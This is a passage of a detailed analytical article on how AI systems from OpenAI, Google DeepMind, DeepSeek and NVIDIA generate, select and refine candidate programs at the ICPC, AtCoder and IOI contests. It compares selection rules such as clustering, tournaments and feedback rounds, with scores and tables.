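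Rohaninejad stressed that the system used "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever". This rules out a harness built for the ICPC, but some general software must have passed the problems to two models, collected their solutions and given them to the selecting model. He also said that OpenAI did not train any model specifically for the ICPC, which leaves open how many older contest problems the models had practised on during their general training.

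OpenAI's post, which VentureBeat quoted at greater length, said the system competed in an onsite AI track with the same problem statements and five-hour limit as the teams. The judge evaluated its submissions in the same way and at the same time as theirs.

In a Codeforces discussion started by jonathanirvings, one user quoted a description of the OpenAI team as "not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment" and suspected that it had more resources. Another found the order in which the system solved the problems implausible because it did not match their difficulty. A third replied that separate copies of the system might have worked on all the problems in parallel, which would explain why the submission times were so close together.

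One user asked how many solutions the models had generated and whether they had tested them extensively. Someone else in the discussion linked to OpenAI's published solutions, but a correct program doesn't show whether it was the only candidate or one of thousands.

### Gemini's agents revise each other's work

Google DeepMind entered an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in the same finals through a remote environment. Lin and Cheng (2025) reported in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that the model started ten minutes after the teams and solved ten problems, eight within 45 minutes. It would have ranked second among the university teams.

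One of the ten was Problem C, which no university team solved. The task was to set the ducts in a network so that liquid fills a group of reservoirs as quickly as possible. Each duct can be open, closed or partly open, so there are infinitely many settings. Gemini gave each reservoir a priority value. For any fixed set of values, dynamic programming finds the best duct settings. The program then has to find the values that constrain the flow most. These values lie at the bottom of a bowl-shaped surface, and the program finds them with nested ternary searches. A ternary search compares two points inside a range, discards the part that cannot contain the lowest point, and repeats.

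According to Lin and Cheng, several Gemini agents (copies of the model that can act on their own) each propose a solution and run code and tests in a terminal. They then revise the solutions in light of all the attempts. AlphaCode's samples were independent, so a good idea in one program could not help another. A Gemini agent could use another agent's slow but correct program to find a mistake in its own fast one. Even perfect selection among the first candidates would miss the corrected program, since it would not be among them.

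When the agents revise earlier attempts, they do part of the selection themselves, because they have to judge which attempts are worth building on. Revision also makes pass@k harder to apply, because attempts that build on earlier ones are not independent.

Lin and Cheng did not say how many agents worked on a problem, how many rounds they had or how the system chose a final program. A commenter in the Codeforces discussion counted 17 submissions for the ten solved problems. If that is right, seven were wrong, and under the usual rules their penalties would account for 140 of the 677 minutes Google reported as its total time. Gemini may therefore have chosen programs less reliably than OpenAI's system on the problems it solved, although the difference could also come from the candidates it had to choose from.

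Lin and Cheng also reported that, in internal studies, a similar version reached gold-medal level on the 2023 and 2024 finals. The ICPC confirmed that Gemini's submitted solutions for 2025 were complete and accepted, but it did not validate the system, the process or the underlying model.

### Hours of attempts at AtCoder

The AtCoder World Tour Finals bring a small group of the world's best competitive programmers to Tokyo each year. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) describes a heuristic division, in which programs compete for the highest score on an open-ended task, and an algorithm division, in which problems have exact solutions. In 2025, OpenAI's system entered only the heuristic division and led for most of the ten hours before Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, overtook it. OpenAI won both divisions in 2026.

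Choosing among candidate programs is usually easier in a heuristic contest, because a system can run them on generated inputs, score the results and keep the best without knowing a correct output. A win there is therefore weaker evidence that a system can recognise correct programs.

The algorithm division is closer to the IOI and the ICPC. OpenAI's system solved all five problems in seven hours and scored 8,300 points. The runner-up scored 4,300, and none of the 12 human finalists solved Problem C or Problem E. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, described the system during the livestream as a model with a small harness to scale compute at test time. The model was comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release, and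 had no internet access.

In tests on earlier contests, the system had typically solved everything in under an hour, and it handled Problems A, B and C in a similar way. D and E were harder than any AtCoder problem the team had seen. After two hours and several attempts, the system had solved neither. It solved D after about three hours and E later. Psyho concluded that AI was past the stage of either finding a solution quickly or being completely helpless.

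These late successes slightly suggest that the harness did more than draw independent samples at a steady rate. Such sampling would yield 3.5 times as many samples in seven hours as in two. At AlphaCode's rate of about five percentage points for each tenfold increase in samples, that would raise the solve rate by less than three points. Solving both remaining problems in that time fits better with a system that learns from its failed attempts or reasons for longer. But AlphaCode's curve may be a poor guide to a much stronger model, and two problems are very little evidence.

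Minaiev's phrase could describe several designs. A harness can scale compute by sampling more candidates and choosing among them, by having the model revise one program repeatedly, or by giving the model more time to think. Even a small harness can use a great deal of compute, since a loop of a few lines can sample a million programs.

### Simpler selection or less disclosure?

OpenAI has published shorter descriptions of its procedure over time, and fewer of the figures that would show how much the procedure contributes. A dash in the table means OpenAI gave no information.

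| System and problems | Candidates | How the system chose | Score with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, IOI 2024 | 10,000 per subtask or problem | Clusters, learned score and test results | 156 |
| o3, IOI 2024 | 1,024 per problem | Most computation used | – |
| OpenAI, IOI 2025 | – | Another model and a heuristic | – |
| OpenAI, ICPC 2025 | – | The experimental reasoning model | – |
| Google DeepMind, ICPC 2025 | – | – | – |
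| OpenAI, AtCoder 2026 | – | – | – |

Selection seems to have become simpler and more general. Several OpenAI researchers described a light procedure, and the company used general-purpose models at both the IOI and the ICPC. A reasoning model that can judge programs in one contest can also judge them in another, without new weights for each format. OpenAI benefits from presenting its results as signs of general ability, but the researchers' accounts are consistent, and nothing in the public record contradicts them.

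A simple procedure can still contribute a great deal, as o3's learned ranking did on Codeforces. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the selecting model at the ICPC made as large a difference or hardly any, because the company has not released the candidates or a score for choosing among them at random.

OpenAI openly mentioned selection in its statements about 2025, so it is misleading to say that its models won without it, but there is no good evidence that OpenAI secretly kept o1-ioi's elaborate strategy. Google's account is more ambiguous, because agents that revise their work together might agree on one program or leave several for a final choice. The public description of the system used at AtCoder in 2026 does not establish that it chose among finished programs.

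Brown's prediction that a model would soon outperform any scaffold also remains untested in public. A year after IOI 2025, OpenAI still used a harness at AtCoder, and has not published the same model's score without one. As of early October 2026, neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have announced a result from IOI 2026 or from a 2026 ICPC final. NVIDIA did enter IOI 2026, with a system that still relied on a scaffold, in the form of an extensive test-time strategy. Ficek and colleagues reported that it scored 535.4 points, more than any human contestant. This does not refute Brown's prediction, which concerned OpenAI's own models.

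## What do sampling and selection add to open-weight models?

OpenAI and Google have not released the models behind their contest results, so outsiders cannot sample more candidates from them or test other selection methods. They can do both with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. NVIDIA researchers have tested such models on the 2025 and 2026 IOI problems and published some of the comparisons missing for the closed systems, including how several selection rules score on the same pool of candidates.

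### From 195,000 programs to 50 per problem

To find a model that wrote good enough programs, Samadi and colleagues first had four open-weight models write up to 5,000 candidates for every subtask of IOI 2025. They counted each model's best result on each subtask, with no limit on submissions. Only gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model from OpenAI, could reach the gold cutoff of 438.3 points, so no selection rule could have won gold with the other three models' candidates. The best model with few candidates is not always the best with many. Qwen3-235B-A22B beat DeepSeek's R1 and the smaller gpt-oss-20b with few samples but gained less from extra samples.

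Their system, GenCluster, chooses its submissions in five steps:

1. gpt-oss-120b writes 5,000 C++ programs for a subtask from a statement that leaves out the other subtasks. GenCluster drops answers without code and programs that don't compile.
2. The model writes 100 input generators and 100 validators. GenCluster keeps an input if at least 75% of the validators accept it, a rule borrowed from o1-ioi, and stops when it has 100 inputs.
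3. GenCluster runs every candidate on all 100 inputs and puts candidates with identical outputs into one cluster. It removes a cluster whose programs print nothing for some input, for example because they crash.
4. The program with the longest chain of thought represents its cluster in a tournament. Each cluster plays ten matches against randomly chosen opponents. In a match, the model reads both programs, scores each from 0 to 10 and names the better one. GenCluster varies which program comes first, because models can favour a position.
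5. GenCluster ranks the clusters by wins and submits one program from each in ranked order. It starts with the last subtask, usually the hardest, and skips subtasks that already have full marks.

In GenCluster's tournament, one mistaken judgment can lose a cluster only one of ten possible wins, whereas in PairJudge RM's knockout it can eliminate the only correct candidate. GenCluster also needs fewer comparisons than S\*, which compares every pair of clusters. For 1,000 clusters, S\* would need about 500,000 comparisons and GenCluster at most 10,000.

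Ten matches per cluster gave a clearly higher score than one, and more than ten added little. Extra matches average out random errors, but they can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time, such as misreading the problem.

In a single run after the contest, GenCluster scored 446.75 points, which would have placed it 26th at the olympiad. According to Samadi and colleagues, this was the first gold-level IOI result with an open-weight model. GenCluster earned full marks on one problem and 22.09 points on its worst, where OpenAI's system earned 65.

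Generating 195,000 candidates for the 39 subtasks took about 7.3 billion tokens, or roughly 37,000 per candidate, and the tournament took another 7.3 billion.

### Seven ways to choose from the same candidates

Samadi and colleagues applied other selection rules to the 5,000 candidates per subtask, always with 50 submissions per problem:

| Selection rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Longest chain of thought | 277.36 |
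| Largest cluster first | 299.87 |
| Random | 300.10 |
| Majority vote | 314.22 |
| Tournament, random representatives | 406.49 |
| Tournament, ranked by average score | 441.11 |
| Tournament, ranked by wins | 446.75 |

Submitting from the largest clusters did no better than choosing at random, because correct programs are seldom the largest group on problems this hard. The majority vote helped a little. For each input, it counts how many candidates printed each output, and it favours clusters whose outputs were common. A small cluster can therefore rank high if it agrees with most candidates on most inputs. However, the vote still relies on agreement among candidates, most of which are wrong.

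The tournament scored 133 points more than the majority vote and 147 more than random choice. It uses gpt-oss-120b, which also wrote the candidates, so the model can often pick out a better program even on subtasks where it rarely writes one. OpenAI's strategy for o1-ioi scored 57 points more than random choice at IOI 2024. The problems and models differ, so the tournament's larger gain doesn't establish that it is the better method.

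Chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 133 points, but the smaller differences are less certain. Ranking by wins scored only 5.64 points more than ranking by average score, and a single subtask can be worth more than that. GenCluster's margin above the gold cutoff was also small, at 8.45 points.

The value of selection grew with the size of the pool. GenCluster scored 332.27 with only 50 candidates per subtask, so each tenfold increase in candidates added about 57 points on average, whereas random choice gains nothing from a larger pool. Even with 50 candidates, GenCluster beat the majority vote among 5,000. Using tokens to judge candidates therefore raised the score more than using them to generate a hundred times as many and taking a majority vote.

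GenCluster's score also fell further behind the score possible with unlimited submissions as the pool grew. Larger pools contained better programs, but the programs GenCluster submitted earned a smaller share of the points the pool could have earned.

### More test inputs, more clusters

More generated tests may not close this gap. They remove more faulty programs from the clusters of correct ones, but they also split programs with slightly different mistakes into more and more clusters, since an additional input can split a cluster but never merge two. Correct programs stay together as long as the inputs are valid and each has one right answer. Samadi and colleagues found that with more inputs the clusters became purer, smaller and more numerous.

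An F1-score measures the purity of the clusters. A program counts as good if it earns the highest score that any candidate achieved on the subtask, and a cluster counts as good if most of its programs are good. The F1-score is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of programs in good clusters that are good, and the share of good programs that are in good clusters. Purity alone is an incomplete measure because if every program formed its own cluster, the F1-score would be perfect, but the system would still have to choose among 5,000 clusters.

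More clusters are a problem because the number of submissions stays the same. If the tournament ranks 2% of the faulty clusters above the correct one, the correct one comes seventh when there are 300 faulty clusters and 61st when there are 3,000. In the second case, 50 submissions don't reach it. The tournament also takes more compute, since every cluster plays ten matches.

In 35 of the 39 subtasks, the best program in the pool was in one of the 50 highest-ranked clusters. But the 50 submissions have to cover all of a problem's subtasks, of which there were up to 12, so they may run out before reaching a cluster ranked 40th.

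### Is long reasoning a sign of a correct program?

The length of a reasoning model's chain of thought varies widely between attempts and is easy to measure. OpenAI used a similar signal for o3, submitting for each problem the 50 of 1,024 candidates that had used the most computation. DeepSeek described a related procedure for IOI 2025 in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025).

DeepSeek's system drew 500 candidates per problem from DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a variant trained only on reasoning data, with a reduced penalty for long answers. It discarded programs that failed the public tests and answers that exceeded the length limit. Another DeepSeek model then removed answers in which Speciale said it could not or would not solve the problem. Of the rest, the system submitted the 50 with the longest chains of thought. It scored 492 points, enough for tenth place. For the ICPC finals, DeepSeek used the same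 filters on only 32 candidates per problem.

Speciale scored 45 points more than GenCluster with 1/65 as many candidates and no tournament. As with o3, better candidates made up for a simpler procedure. But neither company published a score for 50 randomly chosen candidates, so it is unclear whether choosing those with the longest reasoning helped.

When Samadi and colleagues made this comparison for gpt-oss-120b, choosing the longest chains of thought scored 277.36, about 23 points less than choosing at random. Several differences might explain why a rule that accompanied gold-level scores elsewhere did badly here.

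One difference is how extreme the selected candidates were. OpenAI submitted the top 5% of o3's candidates by computation, and DeepSeek submitted at least the top 10% by length. GenCluster's pool averaged 32,500 candidates per problem, so 50 submissions were the longest 0.15%. If moderately long reasoning is a sign of careful work and extremely long reasoning is a sign that the model wasn't making progress, selecting the longest candidates can help at 10% and hurt at 0.15%.

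The prompts also differed. o3 received the whole problem, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* likewise reports its number of candidates per problem. When a model works on a whole problem, a longer chain of thought may come from an attempt at the harder subtasks, which earns more points. gpt-oss-120b received one subtask at a time, so a longer chain of thought could not reflect a choice to attempt harder subtasks.

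Finally, DeepSeek removed refusals and programs that failed the public tests before it considered length. Samadi and colleagues don't describe using either filter, so their first submissions could include an attempt that ran long and ended in a poor guess. Applying DeepSeek's whole procedure to 500 candidates from gpt-oss-120b would test these explanations together.

GenCluster seemed to benefit from representing each cluster with the program that had the longest chain of thought, scoring 40 points more than with random representatives. Both versions submitted each cluster's programs in the same order, from longest reasoning to shortest, so the choice of representative affected the score only through the tournament.

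Samadi and colleagues concluded that longer reasoning is associated with correctness within a cluster, but their experiment measured which programs the judging model preferred, not how often they were correct. The conclusion is plausible. Programs in the same cluster gave the same outputs on 100 inputs, so they differ mainly in speed and in rare cases that the inputs missed, and a model that thinks for longer may deal with more of these. But longer reasoning might also lead to tidier code that the judge prefers. The researchers warned that code style and length can influence the judge and that long reasoning can reflect confusion.

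Samadi and colleagues found that the scores of both gpt-oss models and R1 kept rising as the limit on reasoning length was raised, up to each model's maximum, while Qwen3-235B-A22B stopped improving at about 48,000 tokens. A higher limit can therefore raise a model's score even if the longest of its finished answers are not the best.

### Showing the model its failures

GenCluster uses the judge's verdicts only to decide when to leave a subtask. The model writes all its programs before the first submission and never receives the verdicts. Human contestants use rejections to find their mistakes, and an AI system can do the same.

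NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) introduced a procedure that feeds the verdicts on submitted programs back to the model. In each round, a 14-billion-parameter model writes 20 candidates for every subtask. The system drops candidates that contain no code or fail the public tests. It then chooses one of the rest to submit, using a heuristic called Tail-10 that relies on the model's confidence near the end of its answer.

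The next prompt includes up to five of the most recent failed programs for that subtask, each with its verdict. The researchers chose this limit so that the model would not stay too close to its early attempts. For problems with partial scores, the prompt includes up to three of the best programs so far, with an instruction to write a better one. Once a subtask is solved, its program also appears in the prompts for the problem's other subtasks.

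The *Nemotron-Cascade* model scored 343.37 points on IOI 2025, a silver-medal result. On "Triples", where part of the task is to devise a construction and keep improving it, it scored 90.37, against 75.29 for OpenAI's system and 82 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. This is weaker evidence that feedback works than *Nemotron-Cascade* claims, because GenCluster scored 87.66 on the same problem without showing its model any verdicts.

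In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the procedure with a newer model and 40 candidates per round. The model has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion of them for each token, so running it takes little compute. Within 2,000 candidates it scored 439.28, less than one point above the gold cutoff, and it passed 86 points on "Triples" after five rounds. Within 5,000 candidates, its score rose to 507.66.

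It is unclear whether these scores were obtained within the IOI's limit of 50 submissions per problem. Yang and colleagues allowed up to 50 rounds per subtask, so a problem with several subtasks could exceed the limit if every round ended with a submission for each unsolved subtask. At 40 candidates a round, 5,000 candidates would take 125 rounds. The earlier *Nemotron-Cascade* states that its system made no more than 50 submissions per problem.

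For the 2025 ICPC finals, Yang and colleagues generated up to 1,000 programs per problem and submitted those that passed an initial filter to a judge. They solved ten of the 12 problems, eight of them within 100 submissions each. OpenAI's system had solved all 12 with 20 submissions in total. The result is stronger evidence that the small model can write correct programs than that it can select them.

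Neither NVIDIA team reported a run of the same model without feedback, so the increase from 343.37 to 439.28 could come from the newer model, the larger number of candidates or the procedure.

### Ten different programs at a time

Ficek and colleagues measured the effect of successive rounds more directly with GenCorrect, a procedure for the IOI that makes ten submissions in each of five rounds. In each round, the model writes up to 200 candidates for the whole problem, with a prompt to choose one subtask and focus on it.

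GenCorrect chooses ten candidates that differ as much as possible. It starts with the candidate that looks best by a few simple criteria and then repeatedly adds the one that is least like any already chosen. If C is the set of chosen candidates, the next one is the candidate c for which

min over z in C of [1 − sim(c, z)]

is largest. Here sim(c, z) is the similarity of two programs, based on short sequences of tokens they have in common.

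Suppose GenCorrect has four candidates and starts with A. A's similarity is 0.9 to B, 0.4 to C and 0.2 to D, so GenCorrect picks D next, at a distance of 0.8. D's similarity is 0.3 to B and 0.6 to C. C is now at a distance of 0.4 from the nearest chosen program, while B, which is almost a copy of A, is at a distance of only 0.1, so GenCorrect picks C third.

After choosing ten such centres, GenCorrect assigns every other candidate to the most similar centre and submits the program from each group that ranks highest on a set of criteria. These favour programs that compile, contain the usual parts of a complete C++ program, are longer, and appear more than once in the pool. Token use is only a late tie-break, which favours programs that the model wrote using fewer tokens. One criterion is odd for the IOI because it rewards a main function and commands for input and output, which the prompt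 tells the model not to write.

This rule compares the programs' text, not their behaviour, so two correct programs written in different styles can take up two of the ten submissions, and a correct program can lose its place to a faulty near-copy. Variety is still useful at the IOI, because different programs can earn points on different subtasks and the judge's responses to ten different attempts give the model more information than responses to ten similar ones.

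After each round, GenCorrect records the best score so far on every subtask:

A_r(t) = max(A_{r−1}(t), best score on subtask t in round r).

GenCorrect includes these scores and several earlier programs in the next prompt. It picks the round's highest-scoring program, the strongest program overall, one that does well on the subtask with the most points left to win, and one that broadly covers the remaining gaps. The model must choose one unsolved subtask and may ignore all the earlier programs.

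Ficek and colleagues tested GenCorrect on IOI 2025 with two models they had trained for programming contests, Nano-CC (30 billion parameters) and Ultra-CC (550 billion). The table gives average scores.

| | Nano-CC | Ultra-CC |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate (Score@1) | 291 | 304 |
| GenCorrect, first round | 360.6 | 343.9 |
| GenCorrect, five rounds | 468.2 | 502.0 |
| 200 candidates, all submitted (Score@200) | 461 | 505 |

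With 50 submissions, Ultra-CC came within three points of what it would earn by submitting all 200 independent candidates. This comparison somewhat favors GenCorrect, because its five rounds involve up to 1,000 candidates, and submitting 1,000 independent candidates would earn more than 505 points.

Ultra-CC gained 158.1 points between the first round and the fifth, but the 40 additional submissions would have added some points even without feedback. Ficek and colleagues did not report a run without feedback. If the score rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in candidates between one and 200, 50 random candidates would earn roughly 452 points with Ultra-CC and 417 with Nano-CC. GenCorrect beat both figures by about 50 points, which may be close to the benefit of feedback.

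By the same estimate, ten random candidates would earn about 391 points with Ultra-CC and 365 with Nano-CC. GenCorrect's first round, which uses no feedback, scored less than that with both models. The comparison is rough because the true curve may not be straight and the instruction to concentrate on one subtask may lower the first round's score. But there is no evidence here that the diversity rule alone beats random choice.

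Feedback helped less on the 2025 ICPC problems. Ultra-CC rose from 9.0 problems solved to 9.6 after two rounds and then stopped improving, and Nano-CC rose from 8.6 to 9.4. Ficek and colleagues suggested that the ICPC judge's yes or no gives the model less information than scores on each subtask.

Contest training and the GenCorrect procedure contributed about equally to Nano-CC's improvement over its underlying model. A single candidate from the underlying model earned 130 points. Training it to imitate 1.2 million solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, raised this to 280, and reinforcement learning raised it to 291. GenCorrect then added 177 points. Without the training, submitting 200 candidates per problem earned only 272 points, less than a single candidate from the trained model.

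Across teams, the IOI 2025 scores follow neither the number of candidates nor the size of the model:

| System | Parameters | Candidates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Cascade | 14 billion | up to 1,000 per subtask | 343.37 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 30 billion | up to 2,000 per subtask | 439.28 |
| GenCluster with gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 5,000 per subtask | 446.75 |
| GenCorrect with Nano-CC | 30 billion | up to 1,000 per problem | 468.2 |
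| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 671 billion | 500 per problem | 492 |
| GenCorrect with Ultra-CC | 550 billion | up to 1,000 per problem | 502.0 |

Nobody has run these procedures on the same model, so the table can't show how they rank. But it suggests that a gold-level score no longer requires splitting a problem into subtasks, which multiplies the number of candidates by about six.

### The live run at IOI 2026

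Ficek and colleagues then prepared a version of Ultra-CC for the 2026 olympiad, held in Tashkent in August. They ran it during the two five-hour sessions, before the problems were public. The system had no internet access and kept to the limits of 50 submissions per problem and one per minute. It scored 535.4 points, while the gold cutoff was 361.12 and the best human score was 498.27. Xinhua's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) confirms the human score, achieved by Xu Qiwen of China.

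The AI score comes from NVIDIA's own account. The system was not an official contestant, and the IOI did not supervise the run, which NVIDIA calls an "unofficial, unsupervised benchmark". The problems and their solutions could not have been in the training data, because the run took place before they were published.

The team made three main changes for the contest. They retrained Ultra-CC on solutions by another model, GLM-5.2, which raised the score of a single candidate on IOI 2025 from 50.7% to 59.4% of the points. They enlarged the last round from 200 candidates to 1,000. They also ranked these candidates by running them, much as GenCluster does, but used scoring scripts instead of a tournament. The model wrote a script for each problem based on the criteria for its subtasks.

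The third change sped up the model. The team stored its parameters as less precise numbers and had it predict several tokens at a time. The final configuration ran 3.7 times as fast as the original, but its single-candidate score fell from 59.4% to 52.8%, a loss of about 40 points out of 600. By the rough estimate above, 3.7 times as many candidates would gain about 50 points if the system could submit them all. The gain and loss would therefore roughly cancel out, but speed matters more in a live contest, where five rounds have to fit into one session.

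At its peak, the system used 760 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips. It generated 1,800 candidates per problem, in four rounds of 200 and one of 1,000, for a total of 10,800 across six problems. If these candidates were as long as the model's answers to the 2025 problems, they took about 0.9 billion tokens, compared with 14.6 billion for GenCluster's candidates and tournament. But each token from Ultra-CC requires more computation than one from gpt-oss-120b. Ficek and colleagues acknowledged that the systems in the contest had equal time and submission limits but not equal resources.

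After the contest, the team ran the general version of GenCorrect on the same problems five times. It averaged 521.72 points, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8. The live score was 13.68 points above this average, but the spread suggests that single runs typically differ from the average by about 20 points. The comparison therefore does not establish that the contest-specific changes helped. Ficek and colleagues did not specify whether the later runs used the retrained, faster model. If they did, the comparison tests only the effect of the larger final round.

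The lowest of the five scores was below Xu's, so the system would not beat the best human every time, even on these problems. The margin also depends on the year. On the 2025 problems, the general version averaged 502.0 points, while the winner scored 591.23. The 2026 problems were harder for people, judging by a gold cutoff 77 points lower, but the system scored higher on them.

NVIDIA plans to release the contest model and the code that runs it. Other researchers could then repeat the experiment, compare GenCorrect with and without feedback, and try GenCluster's tournament on the same candidates. They could check the live result only indirectly, because the 2026 problems are now public.
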